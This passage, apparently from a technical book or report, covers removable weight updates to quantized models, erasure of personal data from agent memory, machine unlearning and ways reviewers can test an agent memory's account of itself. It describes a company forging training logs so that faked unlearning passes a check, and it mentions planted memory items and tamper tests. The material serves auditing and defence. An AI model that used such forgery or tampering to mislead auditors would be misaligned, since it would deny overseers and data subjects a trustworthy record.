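where training can give u any value and s is a fixed number, usually 40. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the weight can't leave its cell, whatever happens in training. If tanh comes out at 0.5, the new weight is 0.2245, which still rounds to 0.2.

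The software computes all the u values from two much smaller tables and stores only those tables. For models with 27 to 31 billion weights, an update takes up 0.1 to 0.4 GB. The operator can restore the released model by removing the update. Anyone who rounds the updated weights using the original scales also gets back the released codes exactly. Ordinary quantization software would recompute the scales, which could change the codes of weights that the update left unchanged.

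After each update, the software rounds every weight and compares its code with the original. In two long runs on a smaller model, this check found one weight out of 1.4 billion outside its cell. In a test with an 8-billion-weight model, it found 37,443 weights outside their cells, because some cells were too narrow for the 16-bit numbers that stored the values. Excluding 272,192 weights from training solved that problem.

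To find out how much an update can hold, Liu and colleagues collected 291 facts, including drug approvals, rocket launches and lottery draws, and tested them with 507 questions. A model with 1.7 billion weights answered 1.6% correctly before the update and 95.7% after it. It recalled all 99 lottery draws, which no model could have guessed. Compressed versions of nine models answered between 83% and 99% correctly, although the researchers did not test the three largest before the update.

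Learning the new facts made the model worse at predicting other text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 28.7 to 48.3 on LAMBADA, a set of story passages. Perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed (11.7 to 11.9), but the training had included rehearsal on Wikipedia text. An operator who tested only on that kind of text would have missed the damage.

A separate adapter is a simpler design that gives much of the same benefit. It is a small set of extra weights that software can keep in its own file and apply when the model runs. In a comparison on the same facts, an adapter scored 95.5% and In-Cell Learning 93.3%, with about the same perplexity on LAMBADA. But merging an adapter into the model changes the released codes, while merging an in-cell update doesn't. An operator can always recover a release by keeping a copy of it, so In-Cell Learning is most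 useful when someone else has to confirm that an updated model is still a bounded variation on a particular file.

### Six updates in a row

In the longest test at 8 billion weights, the researchers taught the model six sets of 500 invented facts, one after another. From the second set on, half of the task material was rehearsal from earlier sets. After the second and fourth sets, the researchers re-quantized the model, rounding the updated weights to new codes with new scales. The last column shows recall at the end as a share of recall when the set was new.

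| Set | Recall when new | Recall after all six sets | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 71.5% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 67.5% | 101.2% |
| 3 | 65.9% | 64.9% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 48.3% | 57.6% | 119.2% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 54.7% | 102.1% |
| 6 | 37.6% | 37.6% | 100% |

A second run with a different seed kept at least 92.8% of every set. After each update in both runs, all 6.9 billion weights checked still rounded to the codes in the file in use at the time.

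The model forgot little, but it became much worse at learning. Recall of new facts fell from 0.761 for the first set to 0.376 for the sixth, and from 0.818 to 0.447 in the second run. This decline also inflates the percentages in the last column. Set 4 "kept" 119% largely because the model had learned so little of it at first.

This is partly because each update starts where the last one left the weights, so it has less room to change them. But giving a smaller model the full room for every update recovered only about a quarter of the loss. The researchers attribute most of the loss to tanh, which is nearly flat close to its limits, so training can barely move a weight once it is there.

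Retention depended on rehearsal. In a similar test on the smaller model, recall of the first set ended at 84.9% of its original level with rehearsal of the earlier sets and at 16.7% without it. An operator who wants the model to retain its old knowledge therefore has to keep the old training material.

The model also lost general ability. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, fell from 67.7 to 54.0, and more than half of that drop came with the first set. Its scores on three other tests fell by 3 to 5 points.

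Re-quantization restores the room for new learning but produces a different file. In the first 8-billion-weight run, it changed 33.4% of the codes the first time and 34.6% the second. Across five re-quantizations in three runs, the average score on four standard tests fell by 0.80 points, and it fell every time. The loss was about as large when 1.2% of the codes changed as when 34.6% did.

Re-quantization also merges the effects of the earlier updates into the new codes, so nobody can account for them separately or subtract them from the new file. The builder should therefore archive the old file and its updates before re-quantizing. At 4 bits each, the codes of the 8-billion-weight model take about 3.5 GB, far less than the checkpoints above.

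### What exact recovery doesn't guarantee

An in-cell update changes the model that answers users, even though the released file stays the same. Liu and colleagues write that they "do *not* claim that the release's validation transfers to the updated model." They mean that safety tests, benchmark scores and certificates apply to the released model, so even an operator that tested it thoroughly before release has to test the updated one again.

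In one failed experiment, they trained an ordinary adapter too aggressively on a model with 4 billion weights, then moved every weight back into its cell. The released codes were intact and the check passed, but perplexity on LAMBADA had risen from 24 to about 2 million, and the model answered none of the questions about the new facts.

So the record of an update needs test results as well as a file. In *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026), the system trains a working copy of a small network and puts it into service only if it scores higher than the current version on recent data held out of training. The system logs each decision, so a reviewer can see why it adopted a version. But the test may not cover the behaviour that later causes trouble. In the six-set runs, Liu and colleagues measured performance along the way but didn't use the scores to accept or reject any update.

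### One update per source

Separate updates could help keep track of sources. A hospital and a software company could each write their own update to the same model, and an operator could later remove either one. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving each writer an equal share of the room in every cell, so that the combined updates would stay within the cell. They also trained each update to leave the model's behaviour on other text unchanged.

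Combining two writers' updates lowered recall only from 92.9% to 86.6%. Combining four writers' updates lowered it from 93.6% to 50.7%, and recall of one writer's facts fell to 2.6%. With eight writers, recall was 2.4%.

In another experiment, two writers changed separate parts of the model, so each changed weight came from only one of them. Before their updates were combined, the model recalled 35% of one writer's facts and 39% of the other's. Afterwards, it recalled 23% and 15%. Even a correct source label on every weight would not have separated what the model learned from each writer, because both sets of weights affect the same answers.

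Updates made in sequence are even harder to separate. The operator can go back to the release, or to the state after any update whose file is still available. Removing the second of six updates while keeping the rest is more difficult, because the later ones built on it. Rehearsal makes this harder by teaching the second update's facts again during every later update. Whether an operator can remove such knowledge, and prove that it has been removed, is a question about unlearning.

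### Changing only a few weights per fact

Sparse memory finetuning limits how many weights each fact can change. It uses a model with memory layers, which contain a large table of slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. The model reads only a few slots for any given input. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), by Lin and colleagues, updates only the slots most relevant to the new material. It picks them with TF-IDF, a formula from search engines that here favours slots the new material uses heavily and other inputs seldom use. Changing these slots should disturb little else.

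On factual questions, this method balanced learning and forgetting better than training the whole model or an adapter. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models already trained without them. It reports that this caused little forgetting, while training the whole model severely damaged performance on reasoning problems such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

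Sparse updates would also make it practical to log each change. If learning a fact changes 500 slots with 1,000 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number, saving the old values takes 1 MB. The software can store them with the source of the fact and the time of the change. Restoring those values would undo the update exactly, unless a later update had changed any of the same slots. The log would show where the software wrote each fact, but not which fact caused an answer, because several facts can share a slot.

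For single facts, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieving text from an external store is the natural solution today. Liu and colleagues tested both approaches on 2,000 obscure facts, using a model with 1.7 billion weights. When each fact was a separate sentence in the store, keyword search led to the right answer 97% of the time, compared with 82% for an in-cell update. When the facts were buried in longer paragraphs, accuracy fell to 74% for search with five passages but stayed at 82% for the update. The duration of the database tests fits in one sentence, so it is better kept in a dated note.

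## Deleting on request when the record is meant to last

A reviewer can check the past in an append-only history because nothing is ever deleted from it. Some of the information it holds will be about people, who can ask for it to be erased. A builder therefore has to decide in advance which parts can be deleted and what should remain to show that they were.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. Under Article 17, people can have an organisation erase such data about them "without undue delay" if it no longer needs the data for the original purpose, processed the data unlawfully, or must erase the data under another law. They can also do so if they withdraw consent, or if they object and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue. The right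 also applies to data that an online service collected from a child.

There are five exceptions. An organisation may keep the data as far as it needs them:

- for freedom of expression and information;
- to comply with a legal obligation or carry out a public task;
- for public health;
- for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would probably prevent or seriously impair that work;
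- to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

None of the five exceptions to the GDPR's right to erasure is specific to audit logs. A company that wants to keep an entry has to fit it under one of them, such as the exception for legal claims if a customer is suing over a late release. The GDPR also expects organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so the company needs some record of the deletion. The AI Act, as published in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise, so the GDPR governs where the two conflict.

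Research on agent memory hasn't settled this either. Ding and colleagues list deletion as an open problem and describe forgetting as "a retrieval edit, not an erasure", meaning that the agent stops finding the item but the item is still stored. Their own rules on deletion and traceability also conflict here, because erasing a record that justified an action breaks the action's link to it.

### What each compromise leaves behind

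The toy hash chain from earlier had four entries, of 10, 10, 60 and 60 minutes, with the fingerprints 10, 80, 14 and 57. Suppose the builder has to erase the third entry. Removing it and recomputing the chain gives a final fingerprint of 14, since 7 × 80 + 60 = 620, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 101. Anyone who kept the old final fingerprint, 57, will see a mismatch and won't be able to tell the lawful deletion from tampering.

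If the builder instead erases the number 60 but keeps all four fingerprints, anyone can work the number out. The step from 80 to 14 requires 560 + m to leave 14 after division by 101, and 60 is the only value of m below 101 that works. A real hash function can't be solved like this, but a short secret can still be guessed. A whole number of minutes up to a day has only 1,440 possible values, and a laptop can hash them all in well under a second.

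The usual remedy is a salt, a long random number that the software hashes together with an entry's content to produce a fingerprint. To delete the entry, the software erases both the content and the salt, so nobody can test guesses about the content against the fingerprint. The chain still verifies because it covers only the fingerprints, which remain. The builder has to set this up before the first entry, because converting a chain that covers the content directly would change every fingerprint from the first converted entry onward.

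Hashing is one of four common compromises.

| Method | What remains | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tombstone | A marker that something was deleted, and usually when | The marker's label may itself be private |
| Destroying the key to encrypted content | Unreadable text, with its length and date | Someone kept a copy of the key or of the decrypted text |
| Keeping only the fingerprint | Proof that an entry existed | Without a salt, someone can guess the content |
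| Limited retention | Everything until the deadline, then nothing | The question comes after the deadline, or the request long before it |

Key destruction is the most useful of these for backups. If the software encrypts each person's entries with a separate key, destroying that key makes every copy unreadable at once, including copies on tapes that would otherwise have to be rewritten. It works less well for an agent's live memory, because the software has to decrypt a note to search it or show it to the model, and the decrypted text can end up in an index, a cached prompt or a summary. Messages about two people are also a problem, because each has to be encrypted under somebody's key and only one of the two may want it deleted.

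Retention limits are easy to run and reduce the damage if the store leaks. When a stretch of the log expires, a builder can keep its final fingerprint so that the rest of the chain can still link to it.

### A deleted fact that survives in a summary

On 10 March an engineer called Dana tells the release assistant that she can't support Thursday releases because she has dialysis that day. The software stores her message and writes a note. On 1 April it summarises the month's logs, and the summary includes "Avoid Thursday releases, Dana has dialysis". On 10 April the assistant uses the summary to move a release to Friday, and gives the reason in its plan.

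On 20 April Dana asks for this information to be erased. The software deletes her message and the note. The next day a manager asks why releases never happen on Thursdays, and the assistant answers from the summary.

To delete the fact properly, the software has to start from Dana's message and follow the links forward to everything derived from it.

| Item | What to do |
|---|---|
| The message and the note | Erase them |
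| The summary, including older versions | Erase it and write a new one from the remaining logs |
| Search index entries for all three | Erase them and index the new summary |
| The plan of 10 April | Keep the change of date and erase the reason |
| Backups | Destroy the key, or let them expire |
| The request itself | Record that Dana asked, without copying what she asked to erase |

Cutting the sentence out of the summary is riskier than writing a new summary, because a language model may have repeated the fact elsewhere in different words. The new summary may still include the fact that releases don't happen on Thursdays, since the remaining logs show that pattern, but it will no longer include the reason.

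All of this requires the software to have recorded which items came from which. The plain memory in Motwani's experiment had no such record and kept most of its planted items. A detailed record gives a builder more to delete, but it is also the only practical way to find all the data that must be deleted.

### LEDGER: rules that decide what is current and what is gone

LEDGER, the design Islam and colleagues published in November 2026, builds deletion into the memory from the start. A language model generates proposed claims from each session, and ordinary software determines what happens to them.

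Each claim belongs to a slot, made up of an entity and an attribute, such as "payments-service/database". The software keeps a claim only if its value appears in the text of the message it cites, which removes invented values. It doesn't remove a value that the message mentions only to deny it. Sources have three levels of trust. User messages, tool results and code changes have level 3, documents have level 2, and the assistant's own messages have level 1. The software then applies one of five rules:

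- **Restate:** the value matches the current one. The software adds the message to the list of sources.
- **Supersede:** the value differs and its source is at least as trusted as the current one. The software closes the old entry and opens a new one.
- **Dispute:** the value differs and its source is less trusted. The software keeps it for audit and never retrieves it.
- **Introduce:** the slot has no current value and the source has level 2 or 3. The software opens an entry.
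- **Hold:** the slot has no current value and the source is the assistant. The software keeps the value as unconfirmed until a better source states it.

The paper's database example, part of which appeared earlier, uses four of the rules before it ends in a deletion.

| Day | Source | Claim | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Introduce |
| 3 | Old document | PostgreSQL 12 | Dispute |
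| 5 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Restate |
| 9 | Migration log | PostgreSQL 16 | Supersede |
| 12 | User | "Forget the database" | Erase both entries, the dispute and the messages behind them, and leave a tombstone |

On day 13, the system answers any question about the database, including questions about day 6, by saying that it deleted the information at the user's request. A reviewer who asks why a plan from day 10 assumed version 16 will learn only that the user had the information deleted.

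Erasure may be the right outcome for personal data, but a database version isn't personal data, and nobody has a legal right to have it erased. In LEDGER, users can erase any of their own slots, so an engineer who gave the assistant a wrong figure could remove the evidence by asking it to forget. A builder who needs an audit trail should check what kind of information a deletion request covers before carrying it out.

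The tombstone keeps the slot's name but not its value. This is harmless for "payments-service/database", but a tombstone for "dana/dialysis-schedule" would reveal most of what Dana wanted erased. Replacing the name with a random identifier would fix this, but the software would then need another way to recognise the slot if someone asked about it.

### How well LEDGER works

Many questions aren't about a fact with one current value, so Islam and colleagues also tested a version called LEDGER+EP, which keeps the raw messages and can search them. When someone asks for a deletion, it removes every message the erased value came from, every message that mentions the value, and every earlier message that names the slot. It also removes the assistant's earlier messages about that entity. This will delete some harmless messages too, and the researchers didn't measure how much useful detail was lost.

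The main test used simulated histories of coding projects, in which facts changed, old documents contradicted users, and users asked the agent to forget things. LEDGER+EP correctly answered 91.1% of 526 questions on five histories the researchers had not looked at during development. The same model got 83.3% right when it received the full history with every question. On the five development histories, the figures were 94.3% and 82.1%, so the development results somewhat overstate the system's accuracy.

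In a harder test of deletion, requests described the fact without identifying the messages that contained it. The counts below come from the 512 questions on the development histories.

| Memory | Questions for which a deleted value reached the model | Answers that repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 46 | 4 |
| Keyword search over messages | 39 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 18 | 17 |
| LEDGER and LEDGER+EP | 0 | 0 |

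The first two rows were bound to look bad because, in this set-up, those memories could delete a message only by its identifier, and a description removed nothing. Mem0 could act on the request only through its ordinary update step. The table is therefore better evidence that LEDGER can find what a request refers to than that it deletes better than other systems. The full history contains every deleted value, which suggests that 46 questions gave a deleted value a chance to appear. Even if those questions were independent, zero failures in 46 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%.

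The middle column matters even when the answer doesn't reveal the deleted value. With the full history, the model usually received the request to forget as well and left the value out of its answer, but the value had still gone to the company that runs the model.

On 210 questions from LongMemEval, LEDGER+EP and the full history both scored 74.8%, and LEDGER+EP used 1% of the context (1,087 tokens per question instead of 108,447). With a sample this size, the two systems may still differ by up to six points in either direction. LEDGER+EP got this score in a setting that always adds raw messages to the facts. The setting behind the 91.1%, which searches the messages only when no stored fact matches, scored 70.5% here.

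The researchers generated the coding histories from templates they wrote, with the same ranking of sources that LEDGER uses. Real users write less neatly than the templates. If the model fails to extract a fact, and the message names neither the slot nor any erased value, that message survives the deletion and LEDGER+EP can still retrieve it. Deletion also doesn't reach earlier snapshots of the store, cached model responses or run logs, all of which an auditor would want a builder to keep.

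LEDGER can delete single facts partly because it saves its state as an ordinary file, which the software can rewrite. MutMem, which keeps a signed history of every change, can only purge the whole store. A design with salted fingerprints and a key for each person could probably offer both single-fact deletion and a signed history, but none of these tests covers such a design.

### Retraining only part of a model

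If the developers had trained a model on Dana's message, there would be no entry to erase. The direct solution is to remove the message from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, which is too expensive to do for every request.

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced a way to delete training examples with less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developers divide the data into shards and train one model on each in isolation. They add each shard's data one slice at a time, saving the model before each addition. The software combines all the models' answers to each question. To delete an example, the developers remove it from its slice, return to the model saved before that slice was added, and resume training from there.

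Suppose there are ten shards of four slices each, and every stage trains on all the slices added so far. Training one shard takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of work, and training all ten takes 100. Deleting an example from a shard's last slice takes 4 units, while deleting one from the first slice takes 10. Data that people are likely to withdraw should therefore go in last.

Sharding saves less retraining when deletion requests arrive together, as *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out. Ten requests spread at random over ten shards would affect about 6.5 shards on average, and thirty would affect 9.6. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, which can make the combined system generalise less well, according to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023).

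Besides being faster, SISA helps auditors because an example can have affected only the model trained on its shard, so the developers know where its influence could be without estimating it. The removable weight updates described earlier offer a similar advantage, as long as no later update has built on them. In both cases, the developers also have to destroy the saved versions that learned from the deleted example, even if an auditor wanted to keep them.

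### Why the weights can't prove a deletion

Suppose the company tells Dana that it has retrained the model without her data. If she asks for proof, the obvious thing to examine is the new model.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that this can't work. Training usually averages the corrections from a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. In the earlier model, the single weight is an estimate of how long the tests take. If the weight is 30 and the step size is 0.1, a batch with runs of 10 and 60 minutes, which average 35, moves the weight to 30.5. A batch with runs of 30 and 40 minutes has the same average, so it also moves the weight to 30.5.

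If the 60-minute run must be deleted, a dishonest company can leave the model unchanged and edit the training log to show 30 and 40 instead of 10 and 60. The company could have reached the same weights without the deleted run, so a verifier who repeats the step from the log will get 30.5 and find nothing wrong.

This undermines any definition of unlearning based only on whether the weights match, or nearly match, those of a model that never saw the data. It also undermines the proof-of-learning logs described earlier, which were meant to catch a thief who has only the finished model and would have to invent an entire training history. The owner, who is the suspect here, already has a genuine log and needs to change only the steps that used the deleted data.

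The company chose the substitute batch because it reproduces the effect of the deleted one. Without the 60-minute run, the company would have had no reason to pick 30 and 40. So even if it could have got the same model without Dana's data, that doesn't show that no harm was done.

Researchers disagree about how easy such forgery is in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing attacks don't reproduce an update exactly. Their errors were often several orders of magnitude larger than the differences between honest reruns, so a strict verifier would notice. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds the size of the set of data points that could imitate an update to within an error ε by ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r counts directions in which changes to the data barely affect the update. With d = 100, r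 = 20 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 10⁻⁸⁰. A randomly chosen point will essentially never work, but a forger would search for one deliberately.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can support only the claim that it ran a particular algorithm, in a way that outsiders could check. *zkUnlearner* (2025) supports such a claim with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known forging attacks. Even a perfect proof of this kind would show only how the company made the new model, not that it had destroyed every copy of the old one.

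### Certified unlearning for a model that keeps learning

Certified unlearning gives a mathematical guarantee about the procedure. It requires the published model to be almost indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data. For every set O of possible models,

P(published model in O) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in O) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one than under the other. To achieve this, the developers estimate the retrained weights, calculate how far off the estimate could be, and add enough random noise to hide the difference. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation of the noise has to be about 4.8 times the largest possible error.

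Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, extended this guarantee to a model that learns one task after another. Their learner fits each new task but pays a penalty, set by a number λ, for moving away from its previous weights. In the one-weight model, the rule becomes

new weight = (new duration + λ × old weight) / (1 + λ)

If λ is 1, each new task halves what remains of the earlier ones, and after ten tasks only 0.1% of a task's original effect is left. If λ is 9, 35% is left. A larger λ protects old knowledge and so makes it harder to delete. Because the learner forgets old tasks by itself, developers may need only a little noise to delete a task from long ago.

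For recent tasks, Hu and colleagues use the Hessian, as influence functions do, to calculate what the weights would have been without the deleted data. They tested both approaches on CIFAR-100, a set of labelled images, divided into 30 tasks. They fixed most of the network and trained only its last three layers, which have about 420,000 weights. The "reduced storage" versions discard old information after each deletion.

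| Method | Time | Peak memory | Distance from the retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 951 s | 932 MB | 0 |
| Hessian (Gauss–Newton) | 269 s | 5,679 MB | 0.0087 |
| Same, reduced storage | 265 s | 2,232 MB | 0.0463 |
| Hessian (diagonal only) | 284 s | 1,130 MB | 0.0094 |
| Same, reduced storage | 278 s | 1,114 MB | 0.0451 |
| Natural forgetting | 261 s | 974 MB | 0.0835 |

Natural forgetting only adds noise, so nearly all of its 261 seconds must have been spent on ordinary learning. If so, the deletions took about 690 seconds with full retraining and 8 to 23 seconds with the complete Hessian methods. The diagonal version seems to offer the best trade-off, since it is almost as accurate as the other version and needs a fifth of the memory. After adding noise, the Hessian methods kept accuracy close to that of retraining. The accuracy of natural forgetting depended much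 more on how tightly the researchers could bound its error.

The Gauss–Newton method's final error was about twice as large when people asked to delete old tasks after newer ones had been deleted as when they made the same requests in order.

The guarantee covers the model the developers publish. With natural forgetting, the internal model that keeps learning has no noise and may still hold the deleted information, although Hu and colleagues describe a stricter variant that covers that model too. The complete Hessian methods also store the change in weights that each task caused, and they keep using it after the task is deleted because later corrections depend on it. A person who asked for erasure might reasonably object to this. The reduced versions avoid it, but with about five times the error.

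All of this applies to one simple learning rule and a small set of trainable weights, and nobody has shown that it extends to a large language model. Thudi and colleagues note that an outsider still has to check that the company ran the certified algorithm.

### Evidence for the person who asked

In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) tried in November to give language model providers a way to show that they had deleted material. They set four requirements for an unlearning method: the model should lose the deleted material, it should keep everything else, outsiders shouldn't be able to tell from its answers what was deleted, and the provider should have evidence of the deletion. None of the eleven existing methods they tested on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, met all four.

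The evidence of deletion is the gap between the original model and the unlearned one. For each word fragment in an answer, the provider divides its probability under the original model by its probability under the unlearned one, takes the logarithm, and averages the results across the answer. The gap should be large for deleted material and close to zero for everything else. If an unlearning method leaves the gap too small, further training widens it to a target of 6, which makes a typical fragment of a deleted answer about 400 times less likely than under the original model.

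Anyone who questioned the unlearned model would notice a gap that large, so the provider has the original model draft each reply instead. If the gap shows that a draft contains deleted material, the software rejects the draft, blocks the words in it and has the model write another, up to three times. If every draft fails, the user gets the one with the smallest gap.

The table gives averages over the eleven methods, before and after these additions. A perfect score is 1.

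| Test | Forgets | Keeps the rest | Hides the deletion | Gives evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, model with 8 billion weights | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.96 | 0.75 → 0.99 | 0.94 → 1.00 |
| News articles (MUSE) | 0.58 → 0.89 | 0.57 → 0.38 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.85 → 0.99 |

On the news articles, the system lost a third of its score on material it was supposed to keep. Tiwary and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between deleted and retained articles, which mention many of the same names. Real deletion requests are likely to resemble the news articles more than a list of invented authors. The provider also has to run two models instead of one and score every draft with both.

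The larger problem is that the original model, which learned from the deleted data, stays in service and generates every answer, so the method is closer to a filter than to a deletion. The evidence is also weaker than it appears from the scores, because the provider computes it and can train the second model specifically to produce it. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that if the weights leaked, the gap could help an attacker recover the very data people had asked to delete.

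The replacement answers can also be false. The original model correctly described one invented author, Hina Ameen, as a member of the geology department at the University of Karachi. After the deletion, the system replied that she wasn't tied to any educational institution. If she were a real person, the company would have replaced a true statement about her with a false one.

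## Testing whether a memory's account of itself is accurate

When a company computes the evidence for its own deletions, as in the scheme of Tiwary and colleagues, everyone else has to trust that evidence. A reviewer can instead test a memory from outside, by making a change whose correct result they already know and checking what the system reports.

The five tests below are ordered from the most mechanical to the hardest to interpret. The reviewer should use a copy of the system because some tests damage its records.

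| Test | What a pass shows | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a past state from the log and compare it with a copy saved at the time | The log holds everything that determined that state | That the entries were true |
| Alter a record and run the integrity check | The check detects that kind of alteration | That it detects other kinds, or that the original entry was honest |
| Plant a fact, change it, and ask about both dates | The memory can separate old values from current ones | That it also does so when people mention a change in passing |
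| Delete the fact and search every derived copy | No copy remains in the places searched | That none remains elsewhere, such as in a supplier's logs |
| Remove a cited memory and see whether the answer changes | The memory influenced the answer | That the memory justified the answer |

### Running the first four tests

The reviewer rebuilds the release assistant's memory as it was on 4 March by applying the log entries up to that date to an empty store, then compares the result with a snapshot from that day. The comparison should cover strengths and links as well as text. Someone must have saved the snapshot outside the system at the time, because a snapshot that the software generates from the log on request will always match the rebuilt memory.

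The reviewer should first run the integrity check on the untouched log, because a check that rejects everything would also appear to detect every alteration. Then the reviewer can edit an entry, remove one from the middle, swap two, and cut off the end. Cutting off the end is easy to overlook, because the shortened chain still passes the check and the loss can be detected only with an outside copy of the latest fingerprint. The reviewer can also take further alterations, such as forks, from Saidi's tamper tests for MutMem.

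The planted fact should be one that the model can't guess. Suppose the reviewer tells the assistant on 1 June that the test server is called Heron, and on 8 June that the team renamed it Osprey on 5 June. The reviewer then asks what the server is called now (Osprey), what it was called on 6 June (Osprey), and what the assistant would have answered on 6 June (Heron). A memory that stores only one date for each fact, either when it became true or when the assistant learned it, will get one of the last two questions wrong.

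After asking the assistant to forget the server's name, the reviewer searches for "Osprey" and "Heron" in the raw log, notes, summaries, search index, cached prompts and backups. Unusual names like these are easy to find, but a summary can keep other facts in different words, so the reviewer also has to question the assistant.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this kind of questioning on a larger scale in October, in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* Their benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 simulated conversation histories with 135 requests to forget something. Each history has a twin in which small talk replaces the requests. The twin is necessary because a memory that never stored a fact will seem to have forgotten it. Running on the model Qwen3-32B, the LangMem system correctly answered only 21.9% of the questions about the target facts from the twin histories. Without the twins, most of these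 failures would have looked like successful deletions.

To pass, a system had to lose the information it was asked to forget, resist five kinds of trick question about it, and keep three unrelated facts. In most cases it also had to learn a similar fact afterwards. The researchers tested 19 combinations, each pairing one of three models with one of six memory systems or with the whole history. Sixteen combinations passed no requests, and the best passed two of the 135.

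The scoring makes these results look somewhat worse than they are. A system gets credit for resisting a trick question only if the same question extracts the fact from the twin history, so a trick question that never works counts against the system. But the systems also did badly on the direct questions, where the best score for a memory system was 40.6%. Most had no way to turn a chat message into a deletion, and the simplest stored the deletion request as another message. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a store with a working delete command would do.

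The opposite failure also occurred. With one model, the version that received the whole history failed 81 questions about facts it should have kept, and in 66 of those cases it replied that it didn't have the information. A reviewer should therefore also ask about a fact that should remain after the deletion.

### Retrieved is not the same as used

Removing a cited memory matters most when a reviewer wants to know why something happened, because a log of retrieved notes can't settle that.

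Suppose the assistant cites note 21 as its reason for allowing an hour for tests. The reviewer disconnects the assistant's tools so that nothing gets released, then runs the same planning step 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the assistant allows an hour 18 times with the note and 3 times without it, the note made a difference. If the counts are 18 and 17, the assistant can evidently get the figure elsewhere, perhaps from another note containing it.

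The comparison has to be repeated because a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same, as they did in Saidi's poisoning test. *ConMem* (2026) also compares f(q), the answer to question q without the memory, with f(q, M), the answer with memory M. It evaluates answer quality separately from the memory's effect, so that ordinary variation isn't mistaken for the memory's influence.

An irrelevant memory can also change what an agent does. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gave agents records of corrections from earlier tasks. Records that matched the situation changed 0.29 actions per record, and 0.03 of those changes were harmful. Records shuffled into the wrong situations still changed 0.21 actions per record, and 0.17 of those changes were harmful. The reviewer can therefore get a clearer result by editing the note instead of removing it. If the reviewer changes the note to say 45 minutes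 and the plan changes to match, the assistant is using the figure itself.

Citations are a poor substitute for this test because a citation can be correct even when the cited document didn't produce the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany and then finds a document to cite for it. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from retrieved passages.)

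Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a model's citations move from one passage to another. A model with seven billion weights answered questions from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from an answer into a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model had cited an article about Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. The citations that did not move were not necessarily faithful, because the model might not have needed those passages either.

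The study also shows why an unedited run is essential. In another version, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Between 79% and 90% of the new answers cited that passage somewhere, but this is not evidence that the planted words had an effect, because all of the answers cited it when nothing was planted.

The largest measurement for agent memory comes from *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026). They recorded 8,000 attempts at programming tasks by an agent running on GPT-6 Luna with one of three memory systems. A second model then examined the entries each memory supplied, compared them with what the agent could already see, and followed the agent's later actions.

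On average, 72% to 99% of the entries in a delivery were irrelevant, depending on the system and its settings. The agent made no visible use of 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. It acted on only 0.4% to 4.1% of the entries in an average delivery. If the release assistant's memory behaved like this, a "Uses" row that listed every retrieved note would be wrong far more often than right. It would be safer to label these notes "in context" in the log and reserve "used" for cases that someone has tested.

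More than half of the entries that affected the agent's actions did so only after the step in which they first appeared. A reviewer who removes a memory should therefore let the task continue instead of comparing only the next action. Success rates would not have shown any of this, since the agent solved 72.7% to 73.4% of tasks with a memory and 73.0% without one.

Xu and colleagues did not rerun any task with a particular entry removed. Their judging model counted a memory as used only when the recording showed evidence of it, so a memory that influenced the agent without leaving such evidence would count as unused. A smaller study, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), reached a similar conclusion by looking for known values in the agent's actions. The correct value was in the retrieved text in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in only 30.

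Forty runs for one note is too many for routine use, so a builder would have to reserve the full test for consequential decisions. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) spreads the testing over normal operation. According to Xu and colleagues, it randomly varies which memories the software retrieves, with known probabilities, and estimates each memory's usefulness from the results. The estimate is an average over many tasks, so it may not explain one late release.

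### What the benchmarks leave out

LongMemEval and LoCoMo, the benchmarks behind many of the scores in earlier sections, mainly score answers. LongMemEval includes questions about facts that have changed, but as Xie and colleagues point out, these test whether the agent gives the latest value, not what happened to the old one. A system could score perfectly on both benchmarks even if its log were forged or missing.

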